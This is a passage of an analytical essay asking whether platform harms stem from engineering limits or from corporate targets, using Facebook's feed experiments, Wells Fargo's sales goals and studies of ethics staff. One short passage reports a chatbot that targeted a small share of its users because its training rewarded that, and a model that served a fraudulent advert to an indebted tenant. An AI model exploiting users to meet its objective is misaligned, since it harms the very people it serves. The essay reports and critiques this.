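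The underlying test could still be useful elsewhere. In the shopping feed described earlier, a factor called alpha sets how much weight the ranking gives to advertisers' money. A regulator could ask the company to run the same ranking with alpha at zero and compare what users saw and how they fared. The test would work less well on a video feed, because the formula there may have no revenue term to remove. It contains predicted watch time, which is how the company makes its money.

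## Is the cause faulty engineering or the way companies are run?

Restricting what a ranking formula may optimise will help only if the choice of objective causes the harm. Companies that cannot tell a satisfied user from one who is hooked need better measurement, but it will change very little if managers already know how to protect people and decline to do it.

### Five explanations

The technical-failure explanation attributes exploitation to errors or limits in measurement, prediction or detection. Kleinberg and colleagues make the best case for it, because the company in their model aims only to make users happy and still harms them by assuming that what people do shows what they want. They compare the company to a party host who refills the crisps after a guest finishes them, when the guest was hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. Luo and colleagues point out that feedback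 loops can preserve such mistakes, because a recommender that never offers someone a kind of video she would prefer never collects the evidence that it is wrong.

According to the organisational-incentive explanation, exploitation results from a company's targets, rewards and decision rights, and can occur even if its engineers are excellent. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, took this view when he blamed the company's targets for the harm to teenagers.

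Other explanations place the cause outside the company. Hanson and Kysar's argument about competition implies that a scrupulous company might only lose business to its competitors. Frances Haugen, who leaked many of Facebook's internal documents in 2021, blames weak law. According to Social Media Today, she told Congress she thought Facebook "would get rid of engagement-based ranking" if a reform of Section 230 made it responsible for its ranking decisions.

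Facebook has pointed to causes beyond its control. A spokesperson told CBS News that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. A platform can likewise argue that criminals write scam adverts and users choose what to click.

Outsiders can't tell an incompetent company from an indifferent one until somebody has found a remedy. Once staff have a fix that works, the incompetent company should be more likely to use it. A second test is whether harm changes when a company changes its commercial targets but keeps its technology.

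| Explanation | Once staff have a fix that works | If targets change but technology does not | Earlier case that fits | Earlier case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | The company adopts it, unless the side effects are worse | Harm stays about the same | A short-video platform's campaign to get people to bed increased late-night use | Meta's staff knew which Chinese agencies ran banned adverts but left them unpunished |
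| Organisational incentives | The company weakens or refuses it if it hurts a target | Harm rises and falls with the targets | Instagram tested hiding likes, then released the option switched off | YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos although watch time fell |
| Market structure | The company adopts it only if rivals do | Harm falls, then returns as rivals win customers | $5 billion of Meta's youth settlement depends on its competitors | Meta halved the banned share of its Chinese revenue on its own |
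| Weak law | The company adopts it where the law demands it | Little changes unless penalties change too | Meta verified advertisers in Taiwan under threat of large fines | Google showed fewer search adverts without any law requiring it |
| Causes outside the company | The company adopts it, but harm returns by another route | Harm stays about the same | Some scam adverts blocked in Taiwan moved to other countries | Banned Chinese adverts fell and rose again as Meta's enforcement changed |

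Most of these cases fit more than one explanation in the table. Taiwan's fines, for example, worked by changing what was profitable for Meta, which fits both the organisational and legal explanations. Decisions at Facebook and the American bank Wells Fargo come closer to showing a single cause.

### Facebook's "bad for the world" experiment

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reported that Facebook had asked users whether posts from their feeds were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. In 2020 Facebook's engineers had an effective fix. They trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed.

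The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. Facebook calls each visit a session, and its executives closely watch the number of sessions. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in an internal summary, and it tried again. The second version covered more posts but pushed each one down less. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, visits and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved the change.

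A milder penalty can apply to more posts and still achieve less, as an example with invented scores shows. An infuriating post scores 0.20 and an ordinary one scores 0.12. Halving the infuriating post's score to 0.10 would move the ordinary post above it. Cutting the score by a quarter, to 0.15, would leave the infuriating post on top, even if the same cut applied to thousands of other posts.

Poor detection cannot explain the choice, since the model found the posts and the stronger penalty worked. The summary also does not mention an executive overruling anyone. The engineers themselves looked for another approach after they saw visits fall, so a closely watched metric may have had the same effect as a veto.

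Facebook has a respectable defence. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's reflective self decides whether to open an app and the impulsive self prolongs the visit. A drop in the number of visits, unlike a drop in their length, could therefore mean that people valued the new feed less. But habit and notifications also make people open Facebook. The survey asked what was bad for the world, and a user might enjoy a post that he thinks harms others, then visit less once it is gone. To investigate, Facebook could have asked both groups some weeks later how they felt about their feeds.

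Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told the reporters that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that their sources had no authority over decisions. The second objection is weaker here because the reporters had reviewed the team's written summary. Roose and colleagues did not report how far visits fell, so it is unclear how large a loss Facebook was unwilling to accept. The experiment also concerned harmful posts in general, rather than posts that exploit vulnerable people.

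### Who could stop a change

Besides lost visits, Facebook's internal review process was an obstacle to such changes. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes this process, which staff nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". Every significant change to ranking that aimed to reduce harm needed approval from engineering managers and the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments. If they could not agree, the decision went to Mark Zuckerberg.

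Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the integrity team for Facebook's news feed, backed a proposal called "Sparing Sharing" to reduce the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. Some of these users' accounts were active for 20 hours a day, and someone who reacted to 1,500 posts had far more influence on the feed's ranking than someone who reacted to 15. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, reportedly asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared enthusiastically to sell cookies. Kaplan later said he did not remember the example, but had worried about publishers with keen followers. Zuckerberg approved the change with its weighting cut by 80%, so a post that would have lost 30% of its score would lose 6% instead.

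The objections were often political. One tool would have notified people when they had interacted with false news, and another demoted posts that attracted floods of hateful comments. Employees told Roose and colleagues that policy executives had vetoed the first and restricted the second because both would mainly have affected right-wing publishers or their readers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, denied that politics or lost usage was the reason. He said the first tool had worked less well than hoped, and that the second could let people sabotage a page by filling it with abuse.

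The sabotage that Rosen worried about is a real engineering problem. Lindsey Shepard, who helped to set up the review process, also had a fair point that engineers might let their own politics influence the site. Even so, these disputes suggest that the organisational explanation has to cover more than revenue, because executives can also weaken a fix when they fear a hostile government or bad publicity.

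Some fixes may also reduce use less than executives fear. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative feeds for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these feeds or the usual one. One alternative favoured posts that showed compassion or reasoning and demoted insults, and another added news from credible sources. On average, the alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

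This result suggests that X could adopt such a feed without losing engagement. But people on the alternative feeds reported slightly worse experiences, and the extension worked only on desktop computers.

### Wells Fargo's sales goals

Sales goals at Wells Fargo harmed customers without any machine learning. Branches aimed to sell existing customers more products, such as second accounts and credit cards. Between 2002 and 2016, thousands of employees provided millions of accounts or products under false pretences or without consent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* (2020).

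Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the board's independent directors commissioned, traces how this happened. Head office set sales goals that usually rose every year. Staff called them "50/50 plans" because managers expected only half the regions to meet them. The goals passed down to branches, and regular reports ranked managers against one another. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. Many who fell short feared for their jobs.

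Some employees met their goals by forging signatures and opening accounts in secret. The bank also tracked how many new accounts had money in them, so employees moved customers' money into the unauthorised accounts, a practice known as "simulated funding". Others entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not reach customers for its satisfaction survey. Head office did not have to order any of this. Like a badly specified algorithm, the goals rewarded a count of products, and employees found easy ways to raise it.

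| In one quarter | Spring 2007 | Late 2013 | Early 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations of sales misconduct | 288 | 1,469 | 958 |
| Dismissals and resignations over it | 61 | 447 | 162 |

Misconduct rose as the goals became harder to meet and fell after the bank began to ease them in 2013. This fits the organisational explanation. But the bank also increased its monitoring, and the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practices in late 2013, so fear of getting caught may explain part of the fall.

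The January sales campaign is a cleaner test because the bank raised its daily targets for that month each year while its branches, products and computers stayed the same. In every year from 2008, accounts opened in January were less likely than average to have money put into them. Customers may have been short of money after Christmas, but managers across the bank also blamed the campaign for bad sales.

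The bank's leaders were also offered a fix. In August 2012, a participant at a meeting with Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the retail bank, suggested that the bank stop rewarding staff for selling second accounts to people who already had one. Tolstedt did not agree even to a pilot until 2016. One witness said she was "scared to death" that ending the January campaign would hurt sales for the whole year. Managers called unwanted products "slippage" and regarded some of it as part of doing business.

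The bank instead dismissed individuals, about 1% of the retail bank's staff each year. Senior leaders took this figure as proof that nearly everyone behaved well. Over five years, it amounts to one dismissal for every 20 jobs, and it includes only the people the bank caught. In September 2016 the bank finally announced it would scrap its product sales goals.

Wells Fargo gained little from the empty accounts. Only 1.7% of them incurred fees that the bank did not reverse. Removing them from its headline measure of products per household would have lowered that figure by at most 0.02, for example from 6.16 to 6.14. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle the resulting investigations. So targets can lead to exploitation that does not benefit the company, as long as it benefits the people whose performance the company measures.

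The directors had an interest in blaming executives for withholding information from the board, and Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. But Wells Fargo later admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice that leaders of the retail bank had known of the misconduct as early as 2002 and had refused to change the sales model. The case is strong evidence that sales targets can cause mass harm without machine learning, but weaker evidence about whom such targets hurt most, because the goals rewarded selling to anyone.

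### Staff who measure harm but cannot prevent it

Wells Fargo's regional managers could not change the sales goals despite their seniority. Ethics and safety staff at technology companies often have less authority. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom were doing or had done this work. Their colleagues generally welcomed their ideas but resisted proposals that threatened to delay a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and company leaders set the launch dates.

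Metrics were another obstacle. An intern at a company that depended on engagement had to measure the benefits of slowing users down. His team needed to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by acting, and he never saw evidence that strong. Such evidence is hard to get because harm often appears only after an A/B test has ended. The intern also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams.

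*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on 2023 interviews with 26 ethics professionals at eight companies, describes a similar imbalance. Half of the interviewees worked at social media companies. According to the paper, they could usually identify and measure a problem, but product teams decided whether to fix it. One company had added a fairness metric to its A/B testing software. "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another," an employee said.

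Citing legal risk was the most effective way to change a product team's mind. One participant said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement among executives. This is good evidence for the weak-law explanation, because the same staff with the same tools got different results depending on whether the law supported them. Relying on legal risk also meant that some teams had to drop work on problems that no law covered.

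In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), product managers working with generative AI cited uncertainty about the models they used, unclear responsibility and a lack of incentives as difficulties. The uncertainty is partly a technical problem, but the other two are organisational. Some managers assumed that someone else had already taken care of the risks.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey of this research, reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems. More than 120 mentioned that companies gave work on ethics and safety a lower priority than other development. But more than 120 also found that staff lacked expertise or training, and some found that staff misused the tools they had. Lack of expertise and low priority are hard to separate, because a company that will not pay for training will have untrained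 staff.

Deng and colleagues also report that startups gave this work less support than large companies did, partly because they were struggling to survive. That is some evidence for the market explanation, but it explains little about Facebook or Wells Fargo, which were not struggling to survive. Conditions have improved in some places. Companies now have more dedicated staff, and some include documenting a model's risks in employees' performance targets.

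Nearly all of this evidence comes from what employees told researchers, and only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments. People who work on ethics may also overestimate how often their company should have listened to them. Several people interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* accepted that product managers should make the final decision, because someone has to weigh harm against usefulness and cost.

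### Whether the explanations are rivals

Wells Fargo's sales goals were a measurement failure as well as a management failure. The number of products sold was a poor proxy for what customers needed, just as clicks are a poor proxy for satisfaction. The bank chose to keep this measure even though Tolstedt knew the danger. In 2004 she wrote to a senior colleague that rewarding bankers on sales per day alone was "asking for trouble".

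Software can also do harm when it works exactly as specified. The model that sent the indebted tenant a fraudulent advert predicted his behaviour correctly, and the chatbot that singled out 2% of its users did what its training rewarded. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that neither more data nor more accurate predictions would solve such problems. Better records of what people do on impulse do not show what they want on reflection. Someone has to decide what the system should serve, and in a company, whoever sets the targets usually does.

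It is tempting to ask how much of the harm is technical and how much organisational, but there may be no answer. Suppose a platform has 1,000 scam advertisers. Its software can identify 500 of them, but a revenue guardrail lets the team remove only 200. If nobody removes honest advertisers by mistake, the number of scammers removed is the smaller of the two figures:

| | Guardrail allows 200 removals | No guardrail |
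|---|---|---|
| Software identifies 500 | 200 | 500 |
| Software identifies 800 | 200 | 800 |

Better detection software removes no extra scammers when the guardrail is in place, but 300 more when it isn't. An engineer and a critic of management could therefore give different figures for the value of better detection and both be correct.

Honest mistakes can also turn into a pattern that favours the company. A system might have 100 accidental bugs, half of which raise revenue at users' expense while the other half lower it. If the company investigates anything that loses money, it might fix 45 of the bugs that lower revenue. It has less reason to question good results, so it might fix only ten of the bugs that raise revenue. Of the 45 bugs left, 40 would favour the company. Microsoft's staff avoided this bias when they treated a 30% rise in Bing's revenue per user as a sign that something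 had gone wrong.

Exploitation can begin as an engineering error and become a management decision when someone with authority learns of a workable remedy and rejects it. Before then, managers may still be responsible for not paying anyone to look for such errors.

### The companies' replies

Companies can answer that detecting harm is difficult and that mistakes hurt honest people. Suppose 1% of 100,000 advertisers are fraudsters. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the honest advertisers will flag 900 fraudsters and 1,980 honest businesses. More than two-thirds of the flagged advertisers will be honest, so a company that hesitates to ban them all may be acting responsibly.

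But this argument depends on fraud being rare. Seven in ten of Meta's new advertisers in 2022 were promoting scams or other bad products. If the same system checked those new advertisers and worked equally well, fewer than one in 100 of those it flagged would be innocent. The difficulty of detection also does not explain decisions made after detection has succeeded, as it had in Facebook's experiment and with Meta's Chinese agencies.

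A better objection is that leaks over-represent damning documents. Suppose a company considers 1,000 fixes and adopts 900. If an employee leaks records of 30 that it rejected, the public sees the same documents as it might from a company that rejected 900. The summary of Facebook's experiment is therefore good evidence about one decision, but not about how often the company decides that way. Wells Fargo's investigators had an advantage because they could search 35 million documents and count misconduct in the bank's own database.

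*Minimum Viable Ethics* suggests that a company that tracks harm in its A/B tests could record how often it approves changes that exceed the limit for harm. A regulator could also ask how often the company adopts proposed fixes, then compare the rate for fixes that raised revenue with the rate for equally effective fixes that lowered it. If the rates were similar, the remaining harm would more likely be an engineering problem. If the company adopted nine in ten of the fixes that raised revenue but two in ten of those that lowered it, better engineering alone would be unlikely to help much.
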